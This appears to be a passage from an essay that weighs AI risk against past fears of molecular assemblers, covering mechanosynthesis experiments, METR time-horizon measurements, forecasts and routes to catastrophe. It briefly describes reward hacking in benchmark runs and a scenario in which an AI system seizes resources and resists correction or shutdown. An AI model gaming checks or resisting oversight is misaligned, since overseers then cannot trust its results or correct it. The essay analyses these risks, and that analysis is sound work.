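The company's method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a flat sample by passing a tiny current between the sample and a sharp needle. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, so they struggle to repeat a chemical reaction between needle and sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the needle with a flat-topped silicon probe and scattered tall, three-legged molecules over the surface below. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing needle that images the probe, and it can also remove atoms from the probe or add atoms to it. In the first test, the researchers removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

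Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the method to build something. They worked in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, on silicon covered with hydrogen. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, which left two reactive spots on the silicon.
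2. They knocked a protective iodine atom off one of the tall molecules, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They lined up the carbon pair with the two spots, set the voltage to zero, and brought the surfaces together, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper on each attempt, until a bond formed.
4. They pulled the surfaces apart, and the carbon pair came off the molecule and stayed on the silicon.

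This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The researchers made an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms by moving to a fresh molecule each time. They also added a second carbon pair to one already in place, producing a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before.

The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Smalley had predicted this kind of problem when he said that an assembler's fingers would be too sticky. Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately, replacing its germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

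These results count against a sweeping version of Smalley's objection, because they show that people can form chosen chemical bonds by mechanical positioning, outside water and without enzymes. They don't show that a general-purpose assembler is possible, because each reaction needed a specially designed tool and, for reliable results with carbon, a specially prepared surface. The extreme cold also avoided the jostling that Jones regards as a main obstacle to Drexler's designs, though the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 kelvin.

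The error rates are also far too high for manufacturing. A medical robot of the kind the Nanofactory Collaboration imagined would contain many billions of atoms. At 97% success per step, the best rate that Cowie and colleagues report for adding carbon, a sequence of a hundred steps would finish without a mistake about one time in twenty. Blue and colleagues corrected one error by removing a stray silicon atom, but a factory would have to find and correct an enormous number of errors.

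Other laboratories also need to confirm the results. The three papers are preprints by people who work or have worked for the company, which is trying to commercialise the technology. Blue and colleagues say their data are not public because the data are the company's intellectual property.

As of 2026, mechanosynthesis is a slow laboratory technique that works for a few reactions, and no one has built a nanofactory or a replicator. The laboratory work makes it somewhat less likely that molecular manufacturing failed to arrive because it was impossible, and more likely that it is late or that few people tried. Molecular manufacturing also passes the easier of Nordmann's tests, since the Canadian government funded current research partly because of the imagined results.

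### What people can learn from AI systems they already have

Unlike molecular assemblers, AI systems are already widely used. In "Anticipatory AI Ethics" (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar cites a February 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had more than 400 million weekly users. He points out that Microsoft and Amazon can use a software update to put a new model into products people already have. A few large American technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

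Because AI systems exist, researchers can test claims about their dangers. Lazar's example is discrimination by programs that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed that such programs would treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly in predictable ways, proposed remedies, and argued against using programs that couldn't be fixed. Lazar credits this work with keeping the harm smaller than the early literature suggested. He can't prove this, because nobody knows how much harm there would have been without the research. But developers could measure the bias in a real program, change the program, and measure again. Likewise, when an AI agent violates its instructions, investigators can study what it did.

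People who worried about assemblers in 2000 could do nothing like this, because they had only drawings, calculations and an analogy with the cell. The recent carbon experiments show the limits of calculation. When a tool pulls away from the silicon, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the surface may break. The two bonds have almost equal calculated strengths, so Blue and colleagues could not confidently predict the result. They had to run the experiment, and found that the same tool behaved quite differently on bare silicon and on silicon covered with hydrogen.

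### Is a language model like sunscreen?

A critic can reply that nanotechnology existed in 2004 too. Shoppers could buy stain-resistant trousers, sun creams, and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes. Jones complained in Physics World that most definitions of nanotechnology were impossibly broad, since they included any technology that depended on controlling matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. His division into incremental, evolutionary and radical nanotechnology separates the different meanings:

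- Incremental nanotechnology improves a material by controlling its fine structure. Examples are plastics strengthened with clay particles and cosmetics with more finely dispersed oils. Many of these products came from older fields such as materials science.
- Evolutionary nanotechnology makes very small devices that do something, such as sensors that detect pollutants.
- Radical nanotechnology is the kind Drexler proposed, and includes the assembler.

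Someone who argued in 2004 that grey goo was a serious danger because nanotechnology was already a real industry would have been confusing two different things called "nanotechnology". The industry made products such as sun cream, which can't build anything and couldn't be improved into a machine that can. The critic thinks that people who cite ChatGPT as evidence of danger from superintelligence are making the same mistake. "AI" is as broad a word as "nanotechnology". It covers spam filters, language models that write computer programs, and superintelligence, and only the first two exist.

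The objection is stronger because serious people expected the nanotechnology of 2004 to lead to something much more radical. The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes a 2006 article by Mihail Roco, a chief architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Roco expected the field to expand after 2015–2020 to systems in which single molecules work as devices, and wrote that computers and robots could become extraordinarily small. Nanotechnology had working products, generous public funding and an official forecast connecting them to molecular machines, yet those robots did not arrive. Pointing to AI products and budgets is therefore not enough to answer the objection.

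### What would make today's AI a step towards superintelligence

An existing technology is a step towards a feared one if improving the first brings the second closer. The existing technology may already do a simpler version of the same work, or use the same methods. It also matters whether its developers are trying to build the feared technology, and how much money they have to do so. Mechanosynthesis is a useful third case because it is much closer to an assembler than sun cream is.

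| | Sun cream and coatings, compared with assemblers | Mechanosynthesis in 2026, compared with assemblers | Language models, compared with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a simpler version of the same work | No | Yes, with a few atoms | Yes, for many tasks involving language and computers |
| Uses the same method | No | Yes, for a few reactions | Disputed |
| Developers want to build the feared or more advanced thing | No | They want atomically precise manufacturing | Some AI companies want superintelligence |
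| Money | Large sums, for other purposes | 220 million Canadian dollars planned over five years | Hundreds of billions of US dollars a year for AI in general |

The table shows that language models differ from sun cream in most respects. The dispute over method is the hardest to settle. Lazar discusses it in terms of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has capabilities nobody can yet foresee in detail. He thinks there is a real chance that such AI will arrive within a decade, and that if it does, it will probably resemble present systems at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1 model resembles GPT-2. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, often failed to keep a paragraph coherent, while R1, from 2025, can work through difficult mathematics. Both generate text one small piece at a time, using the same basic kind of neural network.

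Lazar also describes an obstacle that developers overcame without abandoning this design. Earlier language models spent the same amount of computation on every piece of text, whether it was the word "the" or the turning point of an argument, and they tended to continue from a mistake instead of going back. Developers then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make models write out longer reasoning before answering. These models can spend more computation on harder problems and return to an earlier step. Lazar doesn't expect unlimited gains from this, and we can't infer from one success whether developers will overcome the next obstacle.

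His claim about resemblance also depends on when he expects transformative AI. If it arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble current AI, because there is little time to develop anything else. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, can accept this reasoning and still think that language models will not lead to it.

Declared aims are easier to establish but are weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of AI that would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and other companies openly say they are working towards superintelligence. But the Nanofactory Collaboration was just as open about wanting a nanofactory. A declared aim matters more when there are resources behind it. In Physics World, Jones gave two practical reasons why Drexler's route was unlikely to succeed: engineers had no large base of experience to draw on,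 and no big economic pressure was driving the research. Neither applies to AI. Thousands of engineers work on language models, and competing companies have strong commercial reasons to improve them.

Jones also expected apparently frivolous products to fund more ambitious research, just as music players were then funding better data storage. Chatbots may fund more ambitious AI research in the same way. But customers pay for what is useful to them, and companies might earn more by making today's assistants cheaper and more reliable than by pursuing superintelligence.

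The comparison with sunscreen therefore fails, but the critic can compare AI with mechanosynthesis instead. People who want atomically precise manufacturing have made a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. This is a real step towards an assembler, but it would be foolish to conclude from it that assemblers are on the way. Language models are much further along and have far more money behind them. Even if they are a real step towards superintelligence, though, researchers may never manage the remaining steps.

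### Lazar's case for looking ahead

Lazar wrote his essay partly in reply to objections like Nordmann's. He thinks studying the ethics of a technology in advance is especially worthwhile when the technology is progressing rapidly, new discoveries could soon reach all of society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which outcome occurs.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four, though he admits the speed of deployment is contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom he cites, argue that research usually takes a long time to become useful products. Lazar replies that every sector of society already depends on computer systems owned or controlled by companies that conduct or fund advanced AI research. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, he says, Facebook could bring new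 research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months of its presentation at a conference.

Assemblers met only one of the conditions clearly in 2000. The possible outcomes ranged from abundance to extinction, but nobody was making rapid progress. Replicators might have spread quickly by copying themselves, but only after somebody had built the first one. On influence, Lazar says ethicists can advise on whether nanotechnology research should go ahead but usually can't intervene in the technology itself, whereas they can help shape how an AI system behaves.

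Molecular manufacturing also involved choices about design. Drexler later preferred factories without free-roaming replicators, which addressed the main fear directly, but nobody could build either version to check whether the safer one was really safe. AI developers can try a safeguard and see whether it works. However, AI companies decide which safeguards to use, so an ethicist's influence depends on persuading those companies or the governments that regulate them.

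To keep speculation under control, Lazar proposes staying within a technological horizon, the boundary of the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, an ethicist asks which dangers and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems acquired a certain capability, rather than trying to predict everything that will happen. Lazar's main example is the AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Agents might remain too unreliable for most work, become as good as a competent person at using a computer, or become much better. An ethicist can study all three possibilities without deciding which is most likely. For instance, Lazar expects agents to concentrate power further if the large technology platforms control them.

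In 2000, there was no working technology from which to forecast molecular assemblers. Forecasters can now extrapolate from existing work to larger carbon patterns on silicon, but probably still not to a desktop nanofactory.

Lazar says ethicists can usefully prepare for transformative AI, and should do so urgently, if two conditions hold. It must come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and the rest of the world must look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He thinks both conditions will hold, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

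The question about similar systems is the sunscreen objection in another form, so Lazar's framework can't settle that objection. The two answers may also conflict. If transformative AI does develop gradually from today's language models, the intermediate systems might change work, government and science so much that the world no longer looks familiar when transformative AI arrives. Lazar's case is strongest for systems only a little more capable than the present ones, and he and Nordmann need not disagree much about those.

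A result from today's AI may not carry over to later systems. A safeguard that controls a model people can easily supervise might fail with one that does weeks of work by itself, just as a molecular tool that worked on one silicon surface was unreliable on another. But because AI systems exist, researchers can look for such failures in each new one and change the design when they find them. The existence of these systems does not show that superintelligence will follow. That depends on how fast they are improving and whether the improvement will last, and the number of people who use them today is not evidence about either.

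## Is AI progress measured where progress towards assemblers was only asserted?

Researchers have measured AI progress in several ways, in some cases over years of improvement. Supporters of molecular manufacturing had no comparable measurements for assemblers, so forecasts about AI have better support than Drexler's thirty-year forecast had. But the AI measurements are of performance on particular tasks, and anyone who extrapolates from them must decide which to trust and how many years of data to use.

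### What forecasts of assemblers rested on

Drexler and his supporters argued mainly from design studies. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) used standard physics to calculate whether molecular bearings, gears and arms would be stiff and accurate enough to work despite the constant motion of atoms. The Nanofactory Collaboration similarly used computers to study diamond-building reactions. Such calculations can show that a design breaks no known physical law, and can expose a bad design before anyone spends money on it. They can't predict when a design will be built, because they don't measure how quickly engineers are progressing towards it.

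Enthusiasts often based their predicted dates for assemblers on growth curves from other fields, above all Moore's law. That law began as a measured trend, but it tracked the number of transistors on a chip, and chipmakers increased that number for decades without producing a machine that builds by positioning molecules.

Researchers could have tried to measure progress towards an assembler directly, for instance by recording how many atoms a machine placed in a chosen pattern and how often the placements succeeded. The forecasts of 1986 and 2000 do not seem to have used any such record, and there would have been little to record at the time. The recent carbon experiments provide a few of these numbers, but they come from one company over less than a year, which is too little to show a trend.

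### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. METR then runs the AI model on each task six separate times.

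Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the calculation uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which P is 50%), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

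People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, not the model's chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because different people could do them separately.

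### From four minutes to more than twelve hours

The first four rows below come from Lee's April 2026 list in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is from METR's chart, as updated in May.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
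| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours, too long to measure reliably |

The estimated time horizon for the same model can change a good deal when the method is revised. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes under the original method, 3 hours 34 minutes in January, and about 3 hours after the correction.

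The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is much less certain than the earlier ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to locate the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

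Whatever the answer to that question, the data leave very little doubt that there has been growth since 2023, though its speed is very uncertain. If GPT-4's figure of four minutes is right, even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is an eightyfold increase in less than three years, or a doubling about every five and a half months. The top of the interval would mean a doubling every three and a half months.

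A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, scored GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. Index points are hard to interpret by themselves, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates the recent increase at about 14 points a year, which would imply a doubling about every four months. This agrees with recent estimates from METR's data, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule of thumb was derived from models that METR had tested.

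### When would an AI system do a month's work?

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 to a working month takes about 3.8 doublings. How long this takes depends on the doubling time, which depends on the years a forecaster includes. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days. The longer record, starting in 2019, gives about 207 days. Other recent estimates are close to four months.

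The table shows the number of months from February 2026 until a model reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success. The second and third columns of results use the ends of the confidence interval as the starting point.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 5.3 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 15 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| 207 days | 26 months | 34 months | 9 months |

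Starting from 12 hours, the fastest rate gives January 2027 and the slowest gives April 2028. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 widens this range to between June 2026 and December 2028.

Statistics alone can't show which years to use. The long record has more data and is less affected by any one model. But in 2024 developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, so the older trend may no longer apply. The recent pace may not last either. If it came from companies rapidly increasing their spending on this kind of training, growth should slow once that training takes up a large part of their computing budgets.

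The scale may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 probably looks more impressive than it was. The rise from o1's 40 minutes to 12 hours is harder to dismiss, because longer tasks in that range are harder for AI.

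The data also cannot show when growth will stop. METR reports that an exponential curve fits models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, and it sees no sign of the curve levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the early data lead to very different predictions of where the curve will flatten.

So far, extrapolation has erred in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In the other direction, Naam points to the fast scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems complete several-month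 software tasks by late 2026. No measurement comes near that. Drexler and Kurzweil expected molecular manufacturing too early, but a general rule that technologists expect too much too soon fits the record on AI less well.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

METR has too few long tasks. It reports that when it enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times, and it relied on estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks. These problems are worst for the newest models, which matter most for a forecast.

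Human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, biased sample of people drawn from its own peers. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, since its contractors start with little context, like a new employee. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would make the doubling time wrong as well.

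Another difficulty is that models sometimes cheat by passing an automatic check without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. With so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

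AI companies also have strong incentives to do well on the chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes them competing to beat one another's time horizons and spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of continuing the trend. A trend that people work to maintain can still be real, as Moore's law was. But a chipmaker trying to keep up with Moore's law had to produce a denser chip, whereas an AI company might improve its models mainly on the sort of task METR uses.

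### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Witkin says they are also easier than real work because none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and general computer use, though often with poorer data. It found similar exponential trends, starting from very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

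AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

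Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the usual charts are badly misleading. At 80% success, he finds a time horizon on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

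Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% are compatible. On real work, agents fail at a fair number of short tasks but succeed at many long ones, so their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. As a result, the 50% horizon is hours and the 80% horizon is minutes. An employer who can check the work and discard failures may care more about the 50% horizon, while one who needs dependable results will care about the 80% horizon.

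The choice between them changes the forecast more than the choice of years did. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, an agent would complete month-long research tasks at OpenAI 80% of the time in late 2029. If each takes seven months, it would do so in early 2032. Naam would doubt even the 2032 date if growth stays as slow as it was between June and October.

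Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the judgment of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new tests of skills that matter for AI research, including much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning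 works best when a computer can check the answer, which may explain why models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at judgment.

### What forecasters expect

The people most alarmed about AI have recently moved their forecasts earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. But according to the article, most people even in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

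The new evidence they cite most is a METR report on Anthropic from November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

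Others expect slower change. Naam wants forecasters to start from company records of real work, which show smaller gains than benchmarks do. Mother Jones quotes another sceptic, who wrote that METR's report on Anthropic "is missing too much". Cotra, whom the article describes as one of the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

The two sides may also be forecasting different events. A model could complete month-long software tasks in 2027 and still be unable to run a research programme by itself, especially if its judgment improves slowly. The benchmark trend would then have continued, but the intelligence explosion would not have happened when predicted.

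### Is the trend real, and does it lead to the danger?

Under the test drawn from Nordmann's remarks on global warming, the trend must be real and the feared outcome must follow from it without a new capability. AI meets the first condition much better than molecular manufacturing ever did. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so Fithian could recompute the horizons under different assumptions. He found that the scale was distorted, not that the trend was imaginary. Journalists and sceptics have also examined METR's chart in detail. The trend is real for software tasks that a computer can mark. For open-ended work, the evidence covers less than a year and the improvement is uneven.

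AI does worse on the second point. A climate model connects a given amount of carbon dioxide to a range of temperatures and sea levels. No comparable model connects a time horizon of a month, or a score of 180 on Epoch AI's index, to a catastrophe. People who extend the curve to superintelligence assume that the skills it leaves out, such as choosing a worthwhile research question, will improve too or will not matter. That could be right, since speech implants became useful without anyone solving the problem that Nordmann thought stood in the way, but the assumption is about a capability that nobody has demonstrated.

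Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger. A longer time horizon increases the harm a system could do, but the likelihood of that harm also depends on what the system pursues, who controls it and how well the safeguards work. Capability and danger are most closely linked in cybersecurity, one of the subjects METR tests, because an attacker can directly use skill at breaking into computers. The link is much weaker for the fear that AI will overpower humanity, because a system would have to succeed against people trying to stop it, and METR's tasks include no opponents.

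## Does the case for AI risk depend on one disputed mechanism, as grey goo did?

The argument for grey goo was vulnerable to refutation because every part of it depended on mechanosynthesis. The case for AI risk consists of several scenarios in which AI's capabilities lead to catastrophe, and it is vulnerable in the same way only if they all depend on the same doubtful premise.

### Grey goo as a chain

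For replicators to consume the biosphere, four things had to be true:

1. Mechanosynthesis works well enough to make complicated machine parts.
2. Somebody uses it to build an assembler that can copy itself.
3. The copies can live outdoors on sunlight and whatever chemicals they find.
4. The copies get loose and spread faster than people can destroy them.

Refuting any one of these claims is enough to refute the grey goo scenario. Smalley aimed his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objection at mechanosynthesis, and if it had been sound, nobody would have needed to discuss whether replicators could run on sunlight or escape.

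Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps in such a chain has a probability of 0.5 if the earlier ones are true. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06, which falls to zero if a critic refutes any one step. The 0.06 means little, since it depends on how finely someone divides the scenario. Splitting one step in two and carelessly giving each half 0.5 would lower the result to 0.03, even though the scenario would be no less likely.

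Phoenix and Treder worried more about weapons than about grey goo. These weapons would not have to gather raw materials from the environment or escape by accident, but they also depended on mechanosynthesis, so the same objection from chemistry would have ruled them out. Listing several scenarios for AI risk therefore doesn't show that the case rests on more than one disputed mechanism until someone has checked what the scenarios have in common.

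### Four routes to an AI catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that discussions of human extinction from AI generally describe two routes. One is accident or misuse, and the other is an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests. Two more routes, the concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence, could permanently end human control without necessarily killing everyone.

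The misuse route assumes that biology or chemistry permits weapons much worse than existing ones, that AI helps people who couldn't otherwise make them, that some of those people want to use them, and that defences fail. Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-design program that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. The program produced only designs, so an attacker would still have had to make the substances. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, but it is harder to see how one could kill most of humanity by itself.

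The route through misaligned agents has more steps, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as follows. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. The system will tend to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect whatever goal it ends up with from change, because these help with almost any goal. It then becomes far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct it or switch it off, it resists successfully.

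Concentration of power requires that AI can replace the workers, officials and soldiers on whom powerful people now depend, that a small group controls the AI, and that nobody else can take that control away. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), describes an economic version in which AI causes runaway growth and nobody intervenes. A few technology companies could then control most of the world economy, while human workers might be unable to earn even a subsistence wage. Lazar's concern about platforms that control AI agents is similar but does not depend on runaway growth.

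In the last route, people voluntarily hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are useful. Competitors who refuse fall behind, and eventually people can no longer reverse the arrangement. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written an essay on why experts disagree about AI risk, thinks people are already willing to give up this kind of power. He cites trading algorithms, which contributed to a crash in 2010 that wiped out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were killed. These examples show that people delegate dangerous decisions, but they are weaker evidence that people can't take those decisions back, since the markets regained most of their losses the same day.

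### What several routes do to the arithmetic

Suppose three of these routes are independent and each has a 0.1 probability of leading to catastrophe. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If a critic completely refutes one route, the probability falls only to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

Now suppose that all three depend on a shared premise with a probability of 0.3, and that each has a probability of 0.1 if that premise is true. The total probability is 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08, and refuting the premise would rule out all three. These numbers are also illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

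| Structure | Total probability | After one successful refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps in a chain, 0.5 each | 0.06 | 0 |
| Three independent routes, 0.1 each | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Three routes with a shared premise at 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 if the shared premise fails |

The drop from 0.27 to 0.08 exaggerates the effect of sharing a premise, because each route's overall probability also fell from 0.1 to 0.03. If each had stayed at 0.1, the total with a shared premise would be 0.21. Sharing a premise therefore need not make catastrophe much less likely. Its main effect is that a critic can rebut every route at once by refuting that premise.

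The AI routes share at least two premises. One is that AI becomes considerably more capable than it is now. This resembles grey goo's dependence on mechanosynthesis, except that the AI routes need different levels of capability. An AI system excellent at virology but mediocre at everything else could help a terrorist, but it could not overpower humanity. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would rule out only the most dramatic scenarios.

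The other shared premise is that governments, companies and the public fail to respond in time. If they reliably noticed and corrected each danger, none of the four routes would end in catastrophe. This premise is about politics, so no laboratory result can settle it the way chemistry might have settled the argument over assemblers. It is also more likely to be true if AI improves very quickly, which is one reason so much of the debate has been about self-improvement.

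### Thorstad's case against runaway self-improvement

Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis, the view that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in the 1960s. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one.

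Thorstad focuses on the growth this requires. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that the human population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and that a model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off.

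He gives several reasons to expect AI to level off too:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- **A single bottleneck can hold everything back.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
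- **Physical limits intervene.** Chips need energy, factories and materials, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady, linear gains in performance.

He adds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which he finds its defenders have not supplied. Bostrom, for instance, supported his model by supposing that AI systems' capacity had doubled every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law. But by one economic estimate, sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. If that history is a guide, progress gets harder as it continues, which is the opposite of what Bostrom's model requires.

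The bottleneck argument is strong against growth that continues until machines exceed people as much as people exceed mice, but much weaker against a shorter burst. An AI system that became ten times as good at finding software flaws and then stopped improving would fall short of a singularity but would still be a serious problem.

The claim about linear gains is also less certain now. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and the following year METR published one, the time horizon. But Epoch AI's index still follows the pattern he described, rising by a roughly constant number of points for each tenfold increase in computing power. So whether AI's performance is growing exponentially depends on the scale used, and nobody has shown which scale measures intelligence.

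### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

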